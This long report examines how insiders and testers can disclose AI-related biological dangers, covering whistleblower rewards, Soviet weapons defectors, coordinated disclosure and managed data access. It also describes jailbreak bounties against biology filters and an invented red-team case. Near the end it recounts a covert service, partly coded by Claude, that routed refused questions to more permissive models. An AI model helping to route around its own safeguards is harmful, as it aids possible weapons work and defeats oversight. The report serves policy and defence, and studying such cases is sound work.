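The SEC runs the best-known reward programme. It pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards of more than $60 million to 48 people that year. Awards were far higher in the two previous years, at $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments*. A few very large payments can change the total substantially. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

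The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, of which roughly 12,000 came from just two people. Excluding their tips, there were about 300 for every person who received an award. This ratio gives some idea of the sorting involved, but it isn't a success rate, since awards often come years after the tip and a useful tip may never earn one. An office for AI would receive far fewer tips, but it might need a virologist to read some of them.

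Rewards of this kind would do little for Ruth, because they depend on a fine. If her company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, there will be no fine for her to share. In one 2025 case, the SEC paid nothing to a whistleblower who had helped investigators a great deal, because it hadn't collected any money from the wrongdoer when it decided the award.

Even where a developer has broken the law, the sums are small. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would fall just short of qualifying for an award under the SEC's rules. If it did qualify, the highest possible award would be $300,000, about what an Anthropic engineer receives in shares each year. For this reason, Beri and Baker recommend much larger penalties and a bigger share for the whistleblower. Their argument is sound for violations, but neither change would reward someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

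The best report about a biological danger arrives early enough to prevent any harm, but a reward calculated as a percentage of the damage would then be zero. Such a reward could also tempt someone to wait while the damage grows. The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in 2025.

A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for any report that officials found useful, or replace the income of whistleblowers who lost their jobs. It would have to write the rules carefully, because a bounty for proof that a model is dangerous would pay people to get dangerous answers out of it.

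### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that the Soviet Union built from the mid-1970s to develop biological weapons. The work violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for ten years nobody outside the country could prove them wrong.

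Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. He told British officials how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was, and they quietly told the Americans. Hoffman (2010) traces what followed through internal Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about five weeks after the defection and didn't raise the subject. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a private protest. The Soviet government continued to lie, and in August its foreign minister was still working from notes that read, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991, about 15 months after the defection, and came away more suspicious.

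The Soviet Union collapsed that December. A few months later Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme and publicly admitted that it had existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992 and described the programme's full extent. Five military sites had worked on biological weapons, along with nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

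By then the programme had been breaking the treaty for nearly two decades. The public found out later than governments did. A British newspaper identified Pasechnik in 1994, and Alibek was describing his work openly by 1998, when he gave an interview for Tucker (1999), *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union*.

Pasechnik gave his information to people with more power than almost any regulator, and they believed him. They still took more than six months to make a formal protest. They also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters, including the future of Germany. An official who receives Ruth's report may also have other priorities, such as keeping AI companies in California. It is hard to say how much Pasechnik's information contributed to Yeltsin's order, since the government he had fled no longer existed.

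His testimony and Alibek's were nonetheless essential. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains that outsiders learned what they know about the programme from people who had worked in Biopreparat, because the official documents remain secret. Even the managers among them didn't know how the country's leaders had made the main decisions. Russian officials have since resumed denying that the programme was offensive, and Zilinskas believes that parts of it continue.

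### Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute where Soviet scientists had been developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, since the early 1970s. He described the work in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but hardly anyone noticed. The institute dismissed him a few months later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a fuller article in *Moscow News*, and the foreign press reported on it.

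The authorities arrested him the following month and charged him with revealing state secrets. His trial began behind closed doors in early 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests from abroad. He later moved to the United States.

Mirzayanov had revealed that Russia possessed these weapons just as it was preparing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it did in January 1993. Despite his warning, the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals didn't include the new agents. The treaty's members added them only in November 2019, 27 years after the article and more than a year after attackers used a Novichok agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

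Mirzayanov left the chemical details out of his 1992 article, which was alarming enough without them, but included some in his 2008 memoir. He has said that he wanted to get the agents under international control, an understandable aim after 16 years of little progress. But control came 11 years after the book, in response to the Salisbury poisoning. After the poisoning, Russian officials used the published details to argue that other countries could have made the poison, an excuse they could not have drawn from the 1992 article.

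### Pfizer and Texas A&M

Becky McClain's case is closer to what an AI employee might experience. She was a molecular biologist at Pfizer's research site in Groton, Connecticut, and complained to her managers about laboratory safety in the early 2000s. She believed that a genetically engineered virus from a colleague's work had infected her and made her ill. She also said the company refused to give her details of the virus, on the grounds that they were trade secrets.

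Pfizer dismissed McClain in 2005, citing her absence from work. She sued, and in April 2010 a federal jury found that the company had retaliated against her for speaking up and awarded her about $1.37 million. The jury didn't decide whether the virus had made her ill, which was the question she most wanted answered. A court could likewise rule in Ruth's favour without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

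The disclosure at Texas A&M University came from outside the university. In February 2006, a laboratory worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The bacterium was on the federal list of potential weapons, so the university had to report the infection immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it didn't. It also failed to report blood tests showing that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

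The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Texas, found out by requesting the university's records under the state's public information law. It published the story in April 2007, 14 months after the first infection. The CDC suspended the university's research on listed pathogens that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

Several people at Texas A&M must have known about the brucellosis case within weeks, and any of them could have called the CDC. The watchdog group was able to reveal the case only because Texas A&M, as a public university, had to release its records on request, an obligation that private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

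Once the story was out, however, the CDC stopped the work within a few months, by far the fastest response in these cases. The university had broken a clear rule, and an agency already had the power to suspend the work. Owen, the postdoctoral researcher with the protein model, would have neither advantage if he reported that his laboratory was about to publish dangerous weights.

### Public resignations from AI companies

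ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes several AI employees who left their companies over safety as whistleblowers. The word is too strong for most of them, because they warned about the industry's direction but didn't reveal anything specific that their employers had hidden.

The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received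 any shares.

Coxon's subject was future systems that might escape human control, not biology. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was concerned that pressure to win would eventually make it cut corners. He also said that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press "express fear privately", which outsiders couldn't easily observe.

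Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence safe.

A regulator who read all this would have good reason to worry but nothing specific to inspect. If Ruth told the regulator that a test on a certain date had shown large uplift for novices, and that the release report left it out, the regulator could ask for the test. That would be a disclosure, which the company could confirm, explain or be caught lying about.

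Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, which OpenAI's board could check in the company's records.

A worried employee can issue a general warning with much less risk than a disclosure would carry, because it requires no confidential documents and gives an attacker no help. A general warning can also move public opinion when the problem is the direction of a whole industry rather than a single hidden fact. It is a poor substitute for disclosure when a particular model poses a biological danger, because nobody who hears it knows which model to stop.

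Biology has come up in these departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril. But he didn't describe a biological test result or a failed safeguard. In the week Coxon resigned, the news about biology came from Anthropic itself. NDTV Profit's *Threat Actors Tried Using Claude AI To Make Bioweapons* reports that the company announced it had stopped scientists from using Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

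As of late 2026, there appears to be no public case of an insider blowing the whistle on a dangerous biological capability that a developer had hidden. David Relman's public account of the chatbot he tested probably comes closest. Not naming the chatbot may have been responsible, but it meant readers couldn't tell which company to question.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that there has been nothing to report, because insiders may have been afraid or unsure of what they had seen. Officials may also have kept confidential reports secret, as they did with Pasechnik's. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymous totals of the reports that covered employees make. The totals will show whether these employees are making reports, but not how many reports concern biology unless the attorney general chooses to break them down by subject.

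## How can a dangerous finding be reported without spreading it?

David Relman could have published his conversation with the chatbot to prove his point, but that would have spread the dangerous advice he was worried about. Software security researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and their usual solution is coordinated disclosure.

### How it works in software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program writes privately to the company that makes it. The company confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to customers. Then the researcher publishes an account of the flaw, so that other experts can check the work and customers know why they should install the fix. If the company does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway once a deadline passes.

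Researchers set deadlines because vendors used to ignore private reports. In the 1990s some researchers began publishing everything at once, which got flaws fixed but also let criminals exploit them before a fix was ready. A deadline is a compromise between private reporting and immediate publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor does so in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that customers can install the fix.

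A coordinating body sometimes works between the finder and the vendor. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after a self-copying program knocked out part of the early internet. It helps when a finder can't get a reply from the vendor, fears a lawsuit or has found a flaw that dozens of vendors share.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw of that last kind in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The main vendors met in secret and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed and asked other experts not to speculate about it for a month. They worked out the flaw from the little he had said, and the details were online within 13 days. Even a vague announcement can therefore reveal a flaw to skilled people, which is a good reason to have the fix ready first.

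### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found a flaw in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. The software detected dangerous proteins mainly by their resemblance to known ones, so freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin into a version that the software would miss but that might still be toxic.

Horvitz and Wittmann had been preparing a case study for a workshop at the October 2023 meeting that led to the Responsible Biodesign pledge. They dated their internal report 27 October, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website. Horvitz recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that a White House biosecurity official came to the workshop with the paper in hand and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

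They had also approached the top executives of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Thousands of redesigned versions of the toxin got past both companies' screening. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, told The Tech that he tried 10,000 versions and that the program caught almost none.

Microsoft's security staff suggested that the group work like a computer emergency response team, with a small circle of people who could build a fix. Beal first asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to bring in. Telling such a person adds little risk, because they could find the flaw themselves.

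Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. Microsoft's other accounts describe ten months of confidential work. Both seem right, because the first fix dealt with one toxin and the group then had to find out whether it worked for others. The group extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and produced more than 75,000 redesigned versions.

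Around July 2024 the group disclosed the flaw and the fix together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations. By then some of its members had been screening orders for about nine months without knowing about the flaw. Telling them earlier would have let them watch for suspicious customers, but also created dozens more chances for a leak. Keeping the secret was probably the better choice, though it would have been harder to defend if the fix had taken three years.

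Before the update, the screening programs differed widely, and some flagged hardly any of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. Afterwards, they flagged about 97% of that group on average. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools".

The remaining 3% is hard to interpret because nobody made any of these proteins to find out how many were toxic. A later laboratory study, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, used harmless proteins instead. It found some evidence that the design tools were not yet good enough to produce proteins that both kept working and got past the updated software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*,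 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated software mostly held up under a harder test, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

Software updates also do nothing about DNA that nobody screens. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described screening as still mostly voluntary and uneven. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make it mandatory in the United States. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA on site, so no supplier checks the order. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience explains in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that federal policy has only encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers.

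### Two years of arguing over a paper

The group spent far longer deciding what to publish than fixing the software. Wittmann estimates that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. The group consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others thought the possible harm was too great to share anything.

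The group released a cautious early version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The reviewers' objection was reasonable, because readers who can't repeat an experiment have to take the result on trust, and a company that sells screening software might have a motive to exaggerate a threat. But a description detailed enough for any scientist to repeat this experiment would also help an attacker do so.

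The solution was managed access to the findings. The group gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit based in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained on the podcast that they had asked how much each item would help an attacker who could already use the public design tools. This let them publish more than they had expected and sort the rest into three levels:

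- the redesigned sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
- the software that produced them.

Scientists who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material once it stops being dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely, and *Science* is probably the first leading journal to accept such an arrangement.

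The data seem to have been worth sharing. Alexanian found that people who had signed the Responsible Biodesign pledge were more convinced by this work than by earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained few results. But because of the delay, the AI tools tested in the paper were two years old by the time it came out. Diggans would like somebody to repeat the study every six months, though a group that took as long to publish as the first one would have four new studies due before it published anything.

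### A warning with nobody to fix it

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for medicines, made a similar discovery but had nobody to report it to. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company's scientists to speak at a conference about how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, they tested whether their software could propose toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

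Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. They left those new molecules out of the paper. They wrote that they had spent years using AI to design drugs without thinking seriously about misuse, and they wanted others in the field to start thinking about it. They also suggested a hotline for reporting suspected misuse to the authorities.

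Critics could fairly object that the paper publicized an idea that a competent chemist could try to copy with ordinary tools. But publication may have changed little, since known nerve agents are already lethal enough and the difficult part is making them. This second argument equally weakens the case for alarm about the paper and about the danger it describes.

Publishing the warning was defensible because a private report would have had no obvious recipient. Many companies and universities used similar software, so updating one company's product would not have removed the danger from the others. But the scientists could have left out more detail. Their colleagues needed to know that the software could propose known and possibly new poisons, but had much less need to know how the scientists got it to do so.

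### Where the comparison with software fails

Coordinated disclosure worked for the Paraphrase Project because the flaw was in software. A few companies could update their screening programs, and the old versions stopped mattering once customers replaced them. Similarly, if the filters on several companies' hosted chatbots miss the same dangerous questions, each company can repair its own filter within days.

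The developer of an open-weight model can't repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a private report is most valuable before release. After release, the finding is worth reporting to those who can strengthen other defences, such as DNA suppliers and health agencies.

In biology, there is often no vendor that can fix the problem. If a model correctly predicts that some change would make a virus more dangerous, vaccine developers might be able to prepare for it, but they would need years and might never finish.

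Biological details also stay dangerous for longer. Criminals can do much less with a description of a software flaw once customers have installed the fix, whereas a toxin that works today will still work in 2040. The usual 90-day deadline is therefore a poor fit, because a finder who then publishes the details may harm the public far more than she harms the company that ignored her.

Without a deadline, a company could ignore the report forever. But if the company hasn't acted after 30 days, the finder could take the evidence to a regulator or a coordinating body instead of publishing it. The public would then be told that the company missed its deadline, but not what the flaw was. This puts less pressure on the company than the threat of full publication, so it works only if the regulator can act on the report.

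### Restricting the data first

Because nobody can recall an open model, some researchers want to control the data that could make one dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are connected to the safety levels of pathogen laboratories only by their similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
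|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Important traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on users' identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as spread and severity in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
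| BDL-4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their programs there instead of downloading the data, and somebody would check the results before releasing them. English researchers already use a system like this, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records. Training a large AI model in such an environment would need much more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it so that small laboratories can take part.

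The proposal covers only new data, since restricting data already on thousands of computers would achieve little. It also assumes that a model needs detailed data about a dangerous trait to predict it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If future models can do this for the worst traits, the upper levels will protect less than they appear to.

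These restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists around the world urgently needed data on how changes in the virus affected its spread, and much of that data would probably have fallen into the upper levels. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but somebody would first have to declare the outbreak significant, which could delay access to data in the first weeks, when it matters most.

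### Who watches the gatekeepers?

Managed access gives a committee power over other people's research. The committee might favour well-known universities, reject its critics, take too long or allow no appeal. American scientists who want genetic data from patients already apply to committees at the National Institutes of Health. Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints from some of these scientists that decisions took months and seemed arbitrary, and note that appealing is difficult or impossible.

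A private gatekeeper may answer to even fewer people. IBBIS holds evidence that other scientists need in order to check the Paraphrase Project, and several of the people who produced that evidence, including one who works at IBBIS, have an interest in how the checks turn out. Nobody has shown that this has affected a decision, but sceptics shouldn't have to rely on the authors' good will to test the paper's claims.

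IBBIS has tried to limit its own discretion. Alexanian said the committee assumes that most people with a legitimate reason should get access, and looks for grounds to exclude someone. Rejected applicants are told why and can reply if they disagree. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. This is better than the old academic custom of making data "available on request", which let an author refuse or ignore anyone without giving a reason.

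Replying to the same committee is still a weak appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want written rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, wants federal infrastructure for managed access to biological data. A public body can be sued and questioned by legislators, but it may also be slower and less welcoming to foreigners.

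Deadlines are the easiest of these to adopt now. Biohub warns on its *Request for Research Access* form, which scientists use to request restricted terms or sequences on its platform, that a review may take up to 30 days. That wait is tolerable for a year-long project but too long for someone who has to check a danger before next week's release. A gatekeeper could also publish how many people it refuses, how long reviews take and how many appeals succeed, so that outsiders could look for bias without seeing the dangerous material.

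### Paying and protecting testers

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and AI companies now offer them for flaws in their biological and chemical safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past an experimental filter on eight test questions about chemical weapons. More than 300 people tried, four succeeded on all eight, and the company paid out $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat its biological safeguards on all ten test questions with a single method.

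Because the company running a bounty chooses the questions, it can judge success without asking anyone to invent a new biological danger. It also learns about a flaw before criminals do. But a bounty finds only the kind of flaw the company has decided to look for. OpenAI required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. These make sense for the method, but they could also stop a tester from telling a regulator that the company had left a serious flaw unfixed, so a bounty should explicitly allow such reports.

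Testers whom a company hasn't invited take a bigger risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because testers can lose their accounts or be sued. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Software researchers already have a similar protection in the United States, where the Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research.

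Biology makes such a promise harder to keep. A virologist testing whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may type exactly what a terrorist would type. The company can't judge her intentions from the conversation, and its promise wouldn't bind the police. She could register the test beforehand with the company or a coordinating body, stop once she had enough evidence, and store the results securely. Registering with the company gives it some warning, so she may do better to register a surprise test with a regulator or coordinating body.

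DNA companies have a related problem, because a suspicious customer refused by one supplier can try another that may know nothing about the refusal. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection when companies share security information with one another.

### Telling the government before anyone is hurt

California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, but a dangerous test result may not count as one, as Ines's case showed. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, proposed a way to fill this gap. Developers, outside testers and others would report dangerous capabilities to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to the agencies and companies best able to prepare a defence.

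This clearing house could do for biological findings what the CERT Coordination Center does for software. Its staff would know whom to call at a DNA company or a health agency, while a tester who has just found her first serious flaw probably wouldn't. They could also notice when three companies had reported the same problem. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help build a similar route for AI developers so that, before a paper comes out, they can warn the people who need to respond. IBBIS is a non-profit in Geneva, which a tester in India may find easier to trust than an American agency.

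A central collection of dangerous findings would attract spies, and some testers would worry about what the government might do with the findings. American intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members from similarly turning biological findings into weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly developed biological weapons anyway. The clearing house can reduce both risks by collecting as little dangerous detail as possible. Most reports could describe the capability, the evidence and the people affected, while the tester keeps the transcript until a specialist needs to see it.

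### One finding, three reports

In an invented example, Ines tests the biology filters of three hosted models, with the companies' permission. She holds the same 20 conversations with each and finds that all three filters share a flaw. She sends each company a report like this one:

> Your biology filter let through 14 of my 20 test conversations on 2 March. The encrypted file contains all 20 conversations, the model version and settings, and my explanation of the cause. Two other companies have the same flaw, and I am telling them today. Please confirm receipt within three days and send me a fix to retest by 1 April. If you don't, I will ask the regulator to intervene.

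The engineers need the conversations because they can't fix a flaw they can't reproduce. Ines leaves out the other companies' names, which wouldn't help with the fix. She also doesn't explain how somebody could use the answers in a laboratory, since the engineers only have to block those answers.

On the same day she writes to the regulator:

> Biology filters at three companies, named below, share a flaw that lets users get detailed help with work that could contribute to a weapon. Between 60% and 75% of my test conversations got past the filters. I haven't measured whether this help would make a novice more likely to succeed. The companies have until 1 April to fix the flaw, but one plans to release a more capable model on 20 March. I can show your specialists the conversations in person.

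This version leaves out the conversations and the cause of the flaw, because an official doesn't need them to ask a company about its release date. It includes the doubt about uplift, which the engineers don't need but which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to delay a product.

The companies finish their repairs in April, and Ines retests them before publishing the third report:

> In March an independent tester found the same flaw in the biology filters of three AI companies, named below. The filters blocked 19 of 60 test conversations before repairs and 57 after. The tests did not measure whether the models' answers would help a beginner make a weapon. The companies are checking past conversations for misuse, and the regulator has seen the full evidence.

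The public report leaves out the subject of the questions, the cause of the flaw and any hint about which three conversations still get through. The IBBIS committee restricts access to its record of what the screening software missed for the same reason. But the report names the companies, so customers and journalists can question them, and it states that the repair is incomplete.

If one of the three had published its model's weights, Ines would find it harder to decide whether to name that developer. Customers could not ask for a repair to copies already downloaded, and attackers would learn which model to download. She could reasonably give the name to the regulator and to DNA suppliers but leave it out of the public report, although the developer would escape public criticism for the one model that nobody could fix.

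## What happens when a company finds its model being misused for biology?

Because of Ines's warning, three companies are searching old conversations for anyone who exploited the flaw. If they find somebody, they will have to decide whether to report the misuse, and to whom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company, in AI or any other industry, had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

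### Five suspicious projects

| Subject | What worried Anthropic | Peaceful uses | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Gain-of-function research planned at a military institute | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the grant application |
| Bird flu | Research on how the virus adapts to mammals, by someone who probably had samples of it | Early warning of a natural pandemic | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
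| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-linked laboratory with live viruses | Learning how to weaken such viruses | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms | State-backed design of molecules, some of which might paralyse people | Painkillers and antidepressants | Allowed most of it |
| Toxins | Work for a national programme, with deliberately vague progress reports | Medicines | Allowed most of it |

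Nobody in these cases asked for help killing people. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic suspected in each case that the scientists had ties to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity.

Hiding is a warning sign, but these scientists had an ordinary reason to hide because they couldn't have used Claude otherwise. The details that would look odd in any country are more informative. The chikungunya application seemed to come from civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The toxin researcher told Claude to obscure which toxin and viral proteins the progress reports were about. Both details have innocent explanations, since civilian scientists often work with military laboratories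 and many researchers are secretive about unpublished results.

Anthropic argues that an open statement of bad intent usually comes from an amateur, and that a skilled weapons developer will look like an ordinary scientist. Some scientists may not know what their work is for, as happened in the Soviet programme. This is true, but it makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because an innocent vaccine researcher can look just like a weapons developer.

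The amount of help varied widely. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help from its weakest models to be mainly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. A good application can bring in money and save a scientist weeks, but it is far from being a weapon. Anthropic doesn't present the cases as evidence that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible.

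The filter let the last three projects through largely by design, since it is aimed at novices and known weapons, and these projects involved experts studying things that could become medicines. Anthropic concludes that no filter can both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, because a filter can't detect what the user intends. The company wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only through managed access, and to keep enough data about conversations to notice misuse. A drug company with an unpublished discovery would have good reason to object to Anthropic keeping that data.

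### Banned, and back within days

The chikungunya investigation began when the filter blocked the grant application in May 2026. Anthropic's staff looked further because the military institute was involved, and found that the request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks the service relied on. It also told government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

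The operator was back within days.

Within weeks the operator was developing the service again under new identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that took questions Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the scientists had done more than apply for funding. It says it is still banning accounts as it finds them.

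The ban therefore delayed this operator by a few days. Notifying the other AI companies may have been more useful, since only they could stop their models from answering what Claude refused. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say which model received the chikungunya request or whether it answered. If that was an open-weight model running on the operator's own computers, notifying its developer would achieve very little.

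For the other four cases, Anthropic describes bans and improvements to its safeguards but no specific notice to a government. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, which it could establish without deciding what they intended. That leaves open what Anthropic would do about the same research in a country where Claude is available, such as the United States, where it would break no regional rule.

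Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. It didn't say how many had that potential.

### Can anyone check the cases?

Anthropic withheld most details of the organisms and techniques because publishing them would create an information hazard. It also withheld the countries involved and the names of the scientists and their institutions, because these are working scientists it doesn't accuse of intending harm, and publicity could endanger them.

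These are good reasons, but they leave outsiders with only Anthropic's summary. For the hacking cases in the same publication, Anthropic listed technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could look for, and Microsoft had already described one group's methods in July. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the equivalent for the biology cases.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in April. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that withholding its Mythos model served the company's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check its claims. She was talking about computer security, but the objection applies at least as well to the biology cases, because they support restrictions that Anthropic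 already wanted and it published them a month before it filed to sell shares.

However, some of what Anthropic published is embarrassing. A company that only wanted to look vigilant would probably not have disclosed that the operator quickly returned, or that its model wrote a suspicious grant application in an hour. The basic events are therefore fairly credible, though what they mean is much less certain.

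Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic showed its findings to two former officials before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw American defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

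Weber claims more than Anthropic does. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the cases are current public health threats somewhere, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Secrecy could be a sign of a weapons programme, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

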